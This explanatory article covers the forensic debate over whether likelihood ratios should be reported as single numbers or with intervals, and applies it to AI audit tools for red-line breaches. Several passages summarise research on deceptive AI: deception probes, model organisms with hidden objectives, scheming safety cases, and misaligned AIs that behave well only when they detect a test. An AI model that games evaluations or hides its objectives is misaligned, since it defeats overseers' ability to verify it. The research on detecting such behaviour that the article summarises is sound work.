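# Uncertainty about the likelihood ratio in reports that an AI system crossed a red line

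## What is a likelihood ratio, and how can it be uncertain?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable under the first claim as under the rival. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither claim, and a ratio below 1 means that it favours the rival. Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios to report the strength of trial evidence such as DNA profiles, glass fragments and cartridge cases.

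The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Finkelstein and Fairley with one of the first systematic analyses, in 1970, of how Bayes' theorem can help to evaluate evidence at trial, and traces the present use of likelihood ratios to work by Lempert in 1977. Laboratories adopted them much later. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), that institute has used likelihood ratios in all its work since 2010, and a European network of nearly sixty laboratories was moving towards doing the same. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the main forensic bodies of Britain and Ireland, continental Europe, Australia and New Zealand among the approach's supporters.

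Many likelihood ratios are estimated from tests on a limited number of cases with known answers, so the ratio itself can be uncertain. Since the 2010s, forensic statisticians have disagreed about whether an expert should report that uncertainty as an interval around the ratio or account for it in a single number. The same question would arise for anyone judging whether an AI system had crossed an agreed limit, or *red line*, if the main evidence were a verdict from an audit tool that had been tested on few cases.

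### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example that shows why the prior odds and the likelihood ratio must be kept separate. An examiner compares a cartridge case from a shooting with a gun, and the comparison has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The gun came from a search of a database of 100,000 guns, all equally likely to have been involved. The prior odds for any one gun are therefore about 1 to 100,000,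 and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 10. Despite the large ratio, the probability that this gun fired the shot is only about 9%. If detectives had already narrowed the search to eleven guns, the prior odds would be 1 to 10, and the same comparison would give posterior odds of 1,000 to 1.

Forensic experts report the ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. A firearms examiner can say how often marks like these appear when the gun is the right one and how often when it is not, but knows little about the alibi, the witnesses or the motive, and should not weigh them. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, leaves it to the "trier of fact", meaning the judge or jury, to decide which proposition is true, because that judgement depends on all the evidence. It also supplies wording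 that experts should use to warn readers against taking a high ratio to mean that the claim is probably true. That mistake is known as the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy, and a reader could easily make it about the gun from the long list.

*Honey authenticity*, in discussing laboratory reports on adulterated food, gives a second reason: the choice of prior strongly influences the answer and would bring a subjective element into a statement that ought to be objective. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that the ratio, unlike a posterior probability, does not vary with prevalence (the share of compared pairs that come from the same gun), so one test study can serve courts with very different caseloads. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayesian theory does not justify multiplying one person's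 prior odds by another person's ratio.

### From the crime laboratory to the AI audit

A *breach finding* is a formal statement that an AI system or its developer crossed a red line. Like a forensic opinion, it involves two competing propositions, that the breach occurred and that it did not. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the breach occurred, divided by its probability if the breach did not occur.

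An audit tool can usually detect only something narrower than a breach. The Forensic Science Regulator makes a similar distinction between questions about the source of a trace, questions about what someone did, and questions of criminal liability. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* explains that a likelihood ratio for "the suspect committed the crime" needs inputs that a ratio for "the trace came from the suspect" does not, including the probability that the suspect left the trace for innocent reasons. Likewise, a tool may give evidence that a model has a misaligned trait, such as a hidden objective, while the red line concerns deploying such a model or the developer's knowledge of the trait.

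Some audit tools read a model's internal states. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) describes linear probes trained to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. These probes are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a network computes while it produces text. They did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80% of the time on models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. Other tools put a model through staged situations and score only its behaviour.

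A tool's makers need models whose true condition they know in order to measure how often the tool is right. A *model organism* is an AI model that researchers have trained to have a known misaligned trait. Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a collection of 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A *clean control* is a comparison model that researchers believe lacks the trait. A tool's *validation set* is the set of model organisms and clean controls used to measure its performance. A close counterpart in forensic science is the "black-box" study, in which examiners judge constructed cases whose true answers only the researchers know.

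A *flag* is a positive verdict from an audit tool. The *detection rate* is the long-run share of misaligned models that the tool flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the long-run share of clean models that it flags. Both rates are properties of the whole procedure, including the people or software agents who use the tool and the access they have. Anthropic found that tools that produce accurate evidence when tested alone often fail to help the AI agent conducting the audit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an auditing game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which access mattered. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, but the team that could not see the training data failed.

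A scoring error can cause a false alarm. The forum post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a detector that seemed to show OpenAI's model o1 scheming. The scoring program had counted an empty file as a covert violation, on a turn when the model had only been reading. According to the post, the result was so convincing that the team nearly built further work on it.

### The running example

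The following case is invented, and its numbers come from no real tool. A red line prohibits the deployment of any AI system with a certain misaligned trait. Nobody disputes that the developer deployed the system under investigation, so the breach occurred if and only if the system has the trait. The investigators have an audit tool, and its makers tried it on 60 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
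|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean controls | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The investigators then run the tool on the system, and it returns a flag.

Studies such as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* calculate a likelihood ratio by dividing one observed rate by the other. Here the observed detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and the observed false-alarm rate is 0/40, or zero. Ninety per cent divided by zero is infinite. (The same method works for a negative verdict: had the tool returned no flag, the ratio would be 2/20 divided by 40/40, or 0.1, which is evidence of moderate strength that the system is clean.)

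Nobody should report an infinite ratio. Multiplying it by any prior odds above zero yields certainty, so a single flag would outweigh every other fact in the case, including strong evidence of innocence. Forty clean controls cannot justify that. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would still produce no false alarms in 40 clean controls about 45% of the time, and a tool with a 5% rate would do so about 13% of the time. The zero in the table shows only that false alarms are probably not common. Statisticians have several ways of getting a finite figure from such counts, and the figures differ.

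### Three things that may be uncertain

The posterior odds express uncertainty about whether the breach occurred. This uncertainty would remain even if the tool's detection and false-alarm rates were known exactly. For example, if the detection rate is known to be exactly 90% and the false-alarm rate exactly 2%, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 45. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the breach occurred would end with odds of 45 to 100, a probability of about 31%.

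*Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about the rates used to calculate the ratio. It is large in the running example. With a detection rate of 90%, the ratio is 18 if the false-alarm rate is 5% and 180 if it is 0.5%, and either rate could plausibly produce zero false alarms in 40 trials. More testing reduces this uncertainty. For example, 4,000 clean controls without a false alarm would practically rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%.

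The test models may also not resemble the system under investigation. Researchers planted the trait in the model organisms, perhaps through brief extra training. If the system has the trait, it acquired it some other way, and the tool may respond to it differently. Adding more models made the same way to the validation set does not address this problem. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to describe a data set's relevance and quality as well as its size.

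The probability of the evidence if there was no breach is also uncertain. Lund and Iyer stress that a proposition such as "not guilty" usually covers many scenarios, and that the probability of the evidence under it is an average over those scenarios, weighted by how plausible each one is. "No breach" covers both plain harmless systems and harmless systems with some oddity that can set the tool off. Suppose the tool flags 1% of plain systems and 30% of odd ones. If one clean system in a hundred is odd, the overall false-alarm rate is about 1.3%, and with a detection rate of 90% the likelihood ratio is about 70. If one in ten is odd, the false-alarm rate is 3.9% and the ratio falls to 23, even though the tool is the same. A set of 40 controls that happened to contain no odd systems would not reveal this effect.

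An AI system, unlike glass or a cartridge case, may behave differently when it detects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the standard guarantees of statistical inference then no longer apply, because the test results are not a sample of the behaviour that matters. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) illustrates the problem with a deliberately naive calculation that treats the AI's strategy as fixed. It assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves on any given input with a known probability of 1%, independently each time. An observer starts with even odds that the AI is misaligned. Each test the AI passes multiplies those odds by 0.99, so roughly a thousand passes bring them below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned AI recognises every test and behaves well in it, it is just as likely to pass as an aligned one. Each pass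 then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds are still even after a thousand passes.

### Intervals and priors

Statisticians have two main ways to express second-order uncertainty as a range. One is a *confidence interval*, which is calculated by a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For the detection rate in the running example, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If many teams each tested the tool on 20 fresh model organisms and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies between 68% and 99%.

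A *credible interval* does give such a probability, but it requires a *prior distribution*, which is a further assumption about how plausible each possible value of the rate was before anyone saw the data. If every detection rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, then after 18 flags in 20 there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between about 70% and 97%. The two ranges are close here, but they can differ more when there are few data or when the count is zero, as it is for the clean controls, because the prior distribution then has more influence on the result.

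The word "prior" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The court or other decision-maker sets the prior odds that a breach occurred. The expert needs a prior distribution for the tool's rates to calculate a credible interval. An expert who says nothing about whether the system is misaligned may therefore still have to assume something about how often such tools raise false alarms.

With a prior distribution, the expert can also report a single number instead of an interval. The expert averages the probability of a flag over all the detection rates that are plausible given the data, does the same for the false-alarm rates, and divides the first average by the second. The result is the *integrated likelihood ratio*, which forensic papers often call the Bayes factor. Statisticians disagree about whether this number is enough or the reader also needs a range.

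### Do AI reports already use likelihood ratios?

No AI developer, outside evaluator or official body is known to have published a numerical likelihood ratio for misalignment. A developer's system card or risk report may contain one, but for now likelihood ratios have only been proposed for use in breach findings.

AI researchers tend to publish quantities other than the likelihood ratio. Boxo and colleagues, for example, report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which does not determine a likelihood ratio. On a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest cases, a tool with 90% accuracy might flag every deceptive case and 20% of the honest ones, for a likelihood ratio of 5. It might instead flag 90% of the deceptive cases and 10% of the honest ones, for a ratio of 9.

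Other work concerns the probability of the conclusion, which also depends on the prior. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes expressing confidence in the main claim of a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable) as a probability. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to infer a distribution over the objectives a language model might be pursuing. In the forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, the author's personal probability of scheming in a certain class of future AI falls from about 25% to about 15%. That shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.5 if read as a Bayesian update, but the post offers these probabilities as one person's belief.

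Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes closest to using likelihood ratios in practice. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. For each body of test results, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They considered giving numerical answers, but their main text uses five verbal grades instead. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had designed and only weak support to broader claims about deployment. The two reviewers who did this grading found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

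Barrett and colleagues withheld the numbers for three reasons: the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreements were over whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. Using a tool with a validation set partly addresses the first problem, because counts of flags and false alarms replace an expert's guess. The other two problems still apply in full. Twenty model organisms made by similar methods overlap as evidence, and adding more would not establish that they resemble the system under investigation.

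## Why do some statisticians say the ratio must be a single number?

Some Bayesian statisticians hold that an expert who reports a likelihood ratio should give one value, with no interval around it. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016) make this case in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*. They accept that databases are limited and that the frequency of a DNA profile is uncertain. But they argue that a properly calculated ratio already takes this uncertainty into account, so putting an interval around it reflects a misunderstanding of what a probability is. They recommend reporting the integrated likelihood ratio.

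### Probability as a degree of belief

Taroni and colleagues follow the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the British statistician Dennis Lindley in treating a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. On this view, called subjectivism, a probability is a state of mind, not a property of the world like weight or length. A meteorologist and a tourist may therefore have different probabilities for rain tomorrow without either being wrong.

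Comparing bets identifies a single number as a person's probability for an event. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays 100 with a known chance, say 50%. Someone who prefers the rain ticket must think that rain is more than 50% probable. If we adjust the known chance until the person has no preference between the tickets, that chance is their probability of rain. Taroni and colleagues conclude that a probability is always one number, because two different numbers would express two different degrees of belief.

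Suppose someone claims to be 90% sure that their own probability of rain lies between 30% and 50%. De Finetti objected that this leads to an infinite regress, because the 90% is also a probability and would need its own range, as would the probability attached to that range. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue in *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, that people are uncertain about the rain, not about the probability that expresses their uncertainty.

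The betting comparison assumes that people have an exact point of indifference, but many would have no clear preference anywhere between 30% and 40%. Taroni and colleagues admit that finding one's probability can be very difficult, but they regard this as a measurement problem that does not affect the theory. *Reframing the debate* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2016), by the same four statisticians, compares probability theory to arithmetic, whose rules nobody would change just because some people feel that 2 + 2 might not be 4. The comparison is not entirely fair, because addition starts from numbers that people already have, while the expert's difficulty is finding the number.

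Some critics of this argument concede, in slides on the US Department of Justice website, that a ratio carries no uncertainty when the person who calculated it also uses it. However, an expert normally calculates a ratio for someone else to use.

### Proportions and ratios

The regress argument does not apply to a population proportion, such as the share of people in a city who have a certain DNA profile. That share exists whether or not anyone has measured it. Taroni and colleagues agree that an expert can be uncertain about it, estimate it from a sample and give a credible interval. They think much of the confusion comes from calling such a proportion a "probability", and they prefer to call it a chance.

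These statisticians argue that a likelihood ratio is one of the expert's own probabilities divided by another, and that both depend on the data the expert has. The ratio corresponds to nothing in the world that the expert could estimate, so they say that the expert *assigns* it. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* likewise tells scientists that no probability is the "correct" one for an uncertain event, so they assign probabilities rather than estimate them. *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* adds that more data yield a different ratio rather than a more precise version of the old one, because the expert now knows something different.

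Taroni and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the ratio has a true value. In their 2016 paper they write that the true value is unknown and that their assignment is uncertain for that reason, but later in the same section they write that nothing in the world corresponds to the ratio as a whole. The later papers remove the ambiguity. The *Rejoinder* denies that there is any uncertainty about the ratio, and *Reframing the debate* denies that there is a true probability from which it could differ.

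An audit tool's detection rate and false-alarm rate are like the population proportion, because further testing could establish them more precisely. A subjectivist can therefore accept a credible interval for either rate, and objects only to an interval around the ratio calculated from them.

### The derivation for a DNA match

The main example in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* is a crime-scene stain whose DNA profile matches the suspect's. The two propositions are that the suspect left the stain and that an unrelated person did. If the suspect left it, a match is practically certain, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. The denominator is the probability that the stain would have this profile if an unrelated person had left it. That probability depends on the unknown proportion of the relevant population that has the profile, which Taroni and colleagues call θ (theta).

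The expert starts with a prior distribution for θ. Taroni and colleagues use the beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, α and β. They explain it with an urn that contains α white balls and β black ones. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so drawing a white ball makes white more probable next time. Data update a beta distribution in the same way. Its parameters act like counts of imaginary earlier cases, α with the profile and β without it. Setting both to 1 makes every value of θ equally plausible before any data are seen.

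The expert then updates α and β using the laboratory's database. Of the *n* people in it, *s* have the profile, so the expert adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β. If someone else left the stain, the suspect is one more observed member of the population with the profile, so the expert adds 1 more to α.

If the expert knew θ, the probability of the match under the second proposition would simply be θ. As θ is unknown, the expert averages over all its possible values, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The average of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which gives:

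probability of the match if someone else left the stain = (α + s + 1) / (α + β + n + 1)

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this fraction. In a large database, *s* and *n* are much larger than α and β, so the fraction is close to the observed share of people with the profile.

When α and β are both 1, the ratio is (*n* + 3)/(*s* + 2), a result that Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, give in slightly different notation. Suppose that nobody in the database has the profile. The observed share is then zero, like the observed false-alarm rate in the running example, but the formula still gives a finite ratio:

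| People in the database, none with the profile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 51.5 |
| 1,000 | 501.5 |

Slooten and Berger think this is how a ratio should reflect a lack of data. An expert who knows little about the proportion gets a ratio close to 1, which barely changes anyone's odds. Moving a ratio towards 1 because the data are few is called *shrinkage*, and here it happens without a separate correction. Berger and Slooten had made the basic argument a year earlier, in *The LR does not exist* (2016), that the ratio depends on what the expert knows about the proportion, not on the unknown proportion itself.

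The method also works when the numerator is uncertain. In the running example, the audit tool flagged 18 of 20 model organisms and none of 40 clean controls. With α and β set to 1 for each rate, the probability of a flag is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86%, if the system has the trait, and (0 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 2.4%, if it does not. Dividing the first by the second gives an integrated likelihood ratio of about 36. This calculation omits the extra 1 from the DNA formula because the investigators' only observation of the system is the flag they are evaluating.

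Researchers do not always do the full averaging. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to the Rare Type Match Problem*, which deals with DNA profiles that appear in no database, defines the ratio as one expected value divided by another. It then puts single best estimates into the formula and calls the result a hybrid of Bayesian and frequentist methods.

### Why only the average rate matters

Two experts can differ greatly in how sure they are of a tool's false-alarm rate and still arrive at the same ratio. Suppose a tool flags 90% of misaligned systems. One expert is certain that its false-alarm rate is 5%. The other thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Both put the probability that the tool flags a clean system at 5%, so both calculate a likelihood ratio of 18.

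The second expert's ratio should be 18. Calculating the ratio for each possible false-alarm rate and averaging the results may seem more natural, but it gives the wrong answer: the ratio is 90 if the rate is 1% and 10 if it is 9%, for an average of 50. Suppose 2,000 tools, half with each false-alarm rate, are each run on a misaligned system and on a clean system. The misaligned systems produce 1,800 flags. The clean ones produce 100, of which 10 come from the tools with the 1% rate and 90 from those with the 9% rate. There are 18 correct flags for every false one, so someone who started with even odds and saw a flag should end with odds of 18 to 1.

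The average of the ratios is too high because it weights better and worse tools equally, although a false flag is nine times as likely to have come from a worse tool. The integrated likelihood ratio avoids this error by averaging the probabilities before dividing. This reasoning applies to a single flag, and using the same tool repeatedly raises a further problem.

The difference is small when there are plenty of data. In *Panel on Interval Quantifications*, Ommen uses an example in which 29 of 345 people have a profile that matches a trace. With Ommen's prior (α = β = 0.5) and without the extra 1 for the suspect, 1 divided by the average of θ is 11.7, while the average of 1/θ is 12.1. In the running example, with α and β set to 1, the ratio of the averages is 36 but the average of the ratio is infinite, because after 40 clean controls without a false alarm the expert still gives some weight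 to false-alarm rates arbitrarily close to zero.

### Objections to intervals

Taroni and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule contains no instruction for multiplying prior odds by a range, though one can multiply them by each end of it. In Ommen's example, one standard method gives a credible interval of about 8.6 to 17.1 for the ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 10 then become posterior odds between 0.86 and 1.71, or a probability of 46% to 63%. Because that range includes 50%, someone who has to decide whether the claim is more probable than not can't do so from the range alone. The single ratio of 11.7 gives a probability of 54%, so the claim is more probable than not.

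An expert could report only the lower end of the interval, to avoid overstating the evidence. Taroni and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, because it amounts to picking a value of θ that the expert considers improbable. *Reframing the debate* adds that the expert would also have to justify the width of the interval, since 95% is only a convention. The lower end also depends on how it is calculated. Ommen obtains 7.8, 8.2 and 8.6 from the same data with three methods. These differences are small, but they would grow with less data.

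Another objection concerns cases with several pieces of evidence. Single ratios can be multiplied together, provided that each one allows for any overlap with the others, but Biedermann and colleagues find it hard to see how intervals could be combined meaningfully. In their view, an expert who gives an upper and a lower probability has only partly answered the question, and the judiciary must decide whether such a report is worth hearing. *An Argument Against Presenting Interval Quantifications* (2016) concludes more narrowly that these intervals should not be used directly in Bayesian decision-making.

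These statisticians allow the single number to be approximate. Denominators of 0.01 and 0.0102 give ratios of 100 and 98, and Biedermann and colleagues doubt that anyone could perceive the difference in strength. In the *Rejoinder*, Taroni and colleagues accept phrases such as "in the order of 500". They also accept bounds on a physical quantity when the report is about the quantity itself. For example, a law may require the lower 95% bound of a driver's blood alcohol to exceed the legal limit before anyone brings a charge. By the same reasoning, an auditor could report an interval for a tool's false-alarm rate without putting one around the likelihood ratio.

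They accept one kind of distribution for the ratio, if the expert produces it before examining the case. To test a method for comparing glass, an expert takes many pairs of fragments, some from the same window and some from different windows, and calculates a ratio for each pair. The ratios form two distributions, which show how often the method supports the wrong conclusion. In tests of kinship, where researchers simulate pairs of siblings and pairs of unrelated people, the two distributions overlap, so some ratios are plausible for either kind of pair. Taroni and colleagues consider such distributions useful for judging a method but not for evaluating the result in a particular case, where the expert has specific evidence and there is one ratio for it.

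The makers of an audit tool that scores each model could run the same test on their model organisms and clean controls. If a tool only flags or clears a model, there are just two possible ratios, and the test shows no more than the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts.

### Are subjective probabilities arbitrary?

Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2017) argue in *The meaning of justified subjectivism* that even if a likelihood ratio expresses an expert's beliefs, the expert cannot report just any number, because data must constrain the probabilities behind it. The expert must base those probabilities on the relevant information and be able to explain how. They cite the European guideline on evaluative reporting, which requires experts to record the basis for each probability and to use suitable published data wherever possible. Under the guideline, an expert who knows too little to assign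 a ratio may not evaluate the findings.

They argue that subjective probability is needed because some evidence has no relevant test data. In the English case *R v George*, the main scientific finding was a single particle of gunshot residue, found in a coat pocket a year after the killing. The experts considered the finding equally probable whether or not the defendant had fired the shot, a likelihood ratio of 1. Nobody could reasonably have staged a series of shootings and waited a year after each one to examine the coats. Experts sometimes have to rely on judgement for this reason, but an outsider may be able to check very little of it.

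Even good data require judgement. *In defence of subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) gives the example of a DNA profile that occurs once in a million people in a database. To apply that figure to a defendant, someone must decide that the defendant could belong to the population the database represents. The figure is irrelevant if both the defendant and the real source of the stain come from a group the database leaves out.

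The 2026 paper is mainly about the court's prior odds. It recommends *sensitivity analysis*, repeating a calculation with different starting assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. According to the paper, a changed conclusion casts doubt on the strength of the case. The *Rejoinder* had already endorsed the same technique for the inputs to the likelihood ratio. This produces a range of ratios, which a reader could easily mistake for the kind of interval that the paper rejects. Unlike that interval, the range has no probability attached to it. It shows how much the ratio depends on the expert's choices.

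### Dependence on the prior

The choice of prior distribution is the weakest part of the subjectivist case when data are few. Slooten and Berger concede that the ratio then depends strongly on the prior. They recommend integration when it is clear which prior to use, or when there are enough data for all reasonable priors to give similar answers, but admit that it may otherwise be problematic.

In the DNA example, the suspect's own profile counts as one observed case, and this extra 1 limits how far a small α can raise the ratio. With 100 people in the database and none with the profile, the ratio is 51.5 if α and β are both 1, and 68 if both are 0.5. However small α becomes, the ratio cannot rise much above 100 unless β is large.

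An audit tool with no observed false alarms has no such safeguard. After 40 clean controls without a flag, the probability of a false alarm is α/(α + β + 40), and the numerator comes entirely from the prior. If α is already small, halving it roughly doubles the likelihood ratio, which has no upper limit. The figure of 36 for the running example therefore depends a good deal on treating every false-alarm rate as equally plausible, which is an odd assumption about a tool designed not to flag clean models.

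Slooten and Berger reply that data always need interpretation, and that a strong dependence on the prior reflects the expert's real situation. This fairly answers the charge of irrationality, but two careful experts could still report very different single numbers from the same 60 tests. The *Rejoinder* leaves such conflicts to cross-examination, which may work in a trial, where each side can call its own expert. An institution that made breach findings would need an equivalent procedure or an agreed prior.

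### The amount of data behind the number

A single number does not show how much data it is based on. In an example discussed by Slooten and Berger, the unknown perpetrator of a crime in an American city and the accused both write "colour", with the British spelling. One expert assumes that people use this spelling if and only if they come from the United Kingdom, and can therefore use a database of 9,997 people, of whom 98 are from the UK. A more cautious expert uses only the 497 people whose spelling is on record, of whom 3 write "colour". With α and β set to 1, both experts get a likelihood ratio of exactly 100.

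If 100 new records are added, half of them from British people who write "colour", the first expert's ratio falls to 67 and the second's to 11. Slooten and Berger object that this result would be almost impossible if the new records came from the same population, in which fewer than 1% had used the spelling. They consider more realistic results, in which zero to four of the 100 records use "colour". The first expert's ratio is then between 97 and 101, and the second's is between 67 and 120.

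These statisticians think the experts' distributions for the unknown proportion predict how far each ratio is likely to move if more data arrive. That helps someone decide whether to collect more, but it doesn't affect how to update the odds today. They also prove that an expert who enlarges the database should expect the ratio for a match to increase on average, although it may fall in any particular case.

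Their argument is sound for a single update with an agreed prior. It is less helpful to a reader who doubts the prior, since a ratio of 100 from 497 records deserves more suspicion than the same ratio from 9,997. Sjerps and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty and LR*, complain that a single number deprives courts of information they need to judge reliability. Taroni and colleagues ask in the *Rejoinder* why that information is essential, given that the ratio is already the best assessment of the evidence.

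Some supporters of a single number also want experts to explain how they reached it. *Reframing the debate* says that experts should help readers understand the basis for their probabilities, and may mention that the data were limited. Slooten and Berger go further, writing that nobody can examine a likelihood ratio on its own and that the expert should also make available the data, the statistical model and the assumptions. In the running example, such a report would give the ratio of 36, the counts from the validation set and the prior distribution for each rate.

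## Why do others say the ratio should carry an interval?

Other forensic statisticians regard a likelihood ratio as an estimate and think the expert should report its precision. Morrison and Enzinger (2016), in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, argue that the ratio has a true value once the expert has fixed the two propositions, the relevant population and the type of measurement. Nobody knows that value, so the expert estimates it from a sample. Another sample would give a somewhat different figure, and scientists normally report how large such differences are likely to be. Morrison and Enzinger reject the view that the ratio should express the expert's personal probabilities.

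### A true but unknown ratio

Suppose an expert uses a certain set of DNA markers to compare the proposition that the suspect left a bloodstain with the proposition that some other man in the city did. If one in 500 of the city's men have the same profile as the stain, the true ratio is 500, whatever any expert believes. If the relevant population were instead the men of one neighbourhood, the true ratio might be 50. So there is a true ratio only once somebody has chosen the propositions and the markers.

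In *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, a sequel to the earlier paper, Morrison (2017) accepts that these choices are subjective and argues that the expert should state them openly, so that the court can reject the evidence if they were poor. After that, measurements and a statistical model should produce the ratio, and the expert should report it unchanged. An expert who cannot adjust the final figure has less opportunity to bias it, knowingly or not, towards the answer that others expect.

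Biedermann and colleagues reply that a scientist, not a system, gives evidence at a trial, and that the court needs the scientist's own probability of the findings under each proposition. The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Both can accept that an audit tool has a true detection rate and a true false-alarm rate, but only Morrison and Enzinger would call the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate the likelihood ratio, a true value that an estimate can differ from.

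The journal *Science & Justice* ran a special issue on the dispute. Its introduction, *Special issue on measuring and reporting the precision of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016), limits the debate to precision, as opposed to accuracy. An interval around an audit tool's ratio would likewise show only how much the ratio might change if the tool's makers tested another 60 models of the same kind. It would not account for the possibility that the system under investigation is unlike all of them.

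### Three questions about intervals

In a project that began in 2009, the statistician Christopher Saunders proposed constructing intervals for likelihood ratios in the examination of disputed documents. He became worried when he could not say what the intervals meant or how anyone should use one to update a belief. In *Panel on the use of Interval Quantifications*, Saunders (2016) asked a panel at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) what unknown quantity such an interval is for, how a decision-maker can use it logically and coherently, and whether presenting it does any harm. NIST's *How to Quantify the Weight of Forensic Evidence*, an account of the two-day meeting, reports that there was still no firm consensus on how to calculate a likelihood ratio.

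The panellist Marjan Sjerps, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, defended intervals. In *Intervals for LRs panel*, Sjerps (2016) answers the first question much as Morrison and Enzinger would. The interval is for the formula that gives the ratio, such as 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of the population with a certain profile. That formula has a true value, and the interval shows how uncertain the estimate of that value is.

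Sjerps suggests that a decision-maker who sees the interval may ask for more research, conclude that the figure is reliable enough to use, or choose not to be logical and coherent and give the suspect the benefit of the doubt. Sjerps agrees that an interval may confuse people if the expert does not explain it. But leaving it out may confuse them too, because they hear that the expert calculated the ratio from a limited dataset and yet that it has no uncertainty.

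None of this tells a decision-maker how to get from an interval to a probability. *Sampling uncertainty* (2007), a set of workshop slides from the International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG), ends with a challenge to give premises under which two cases with the same best estimate should be decided differently because one interval is wider.

Giving the suspect the benefit of the doubt would be such a premise, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on who is on trial. Ommen, another panellist, imagines a trace that must have come from either Fred or Bob. The other evidence makes it 90% probable that it came from Fred, and the interval for the ratio in favour of Fred runs from 5 to 100. If Fred is on trial, the cautious choice is 5, which raises the probability that the trace is his to 98%. If Bob is on trial, the cautious choice is 100, the figure most favourable to Bob, and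 the probability that the trace is Fred's rises to 99.9%. (Ommen gives 92% for the second case, but that calculation inverts the prior odds.) A deliberately low ratio also gives the accused the benefit of the doubt twice, because a criminal court already gives it by requiring a high standard of proof.

### Weak evidence or little data?

Sjerps makes a stronger argument in suggesting that an interval can show when more research is worthwhile. An integrated likelihood ratio near 1 may mean that the evidence is weak or that the dataset is small, and the reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

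Berger and Slooten's formula for a DNA match, with its flat prior, gives a ratio of 6.5 both for a database of ten people, none of whom has the profile, and for a database of 10,000 people, of whom 1,537 have it. In the larger database the profile is common, and further sampling would hardly change the ratio. In the smaller one, the profile may well be rare, but ten people are too few to tell. If the next 990 people also lacked it, the ratio would rise to about 500.

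An investigator would want to respond differently to a ratio based on little testing than to the same ratio based on a lot. Suppose an audit tool's makers have tried it on one model organism, which it flagged, and one clean control, which it did not. With the same flat prior for each flag rate, a flag has an integrated likelihood ratio of 2. A tool that flagged 800 of 1,000 model organisms and 400 of 1,000 clean controls would have practically the same ratio. More testing might show that the first tool is excellent, but more testing of the second wouldn't be worth the money.

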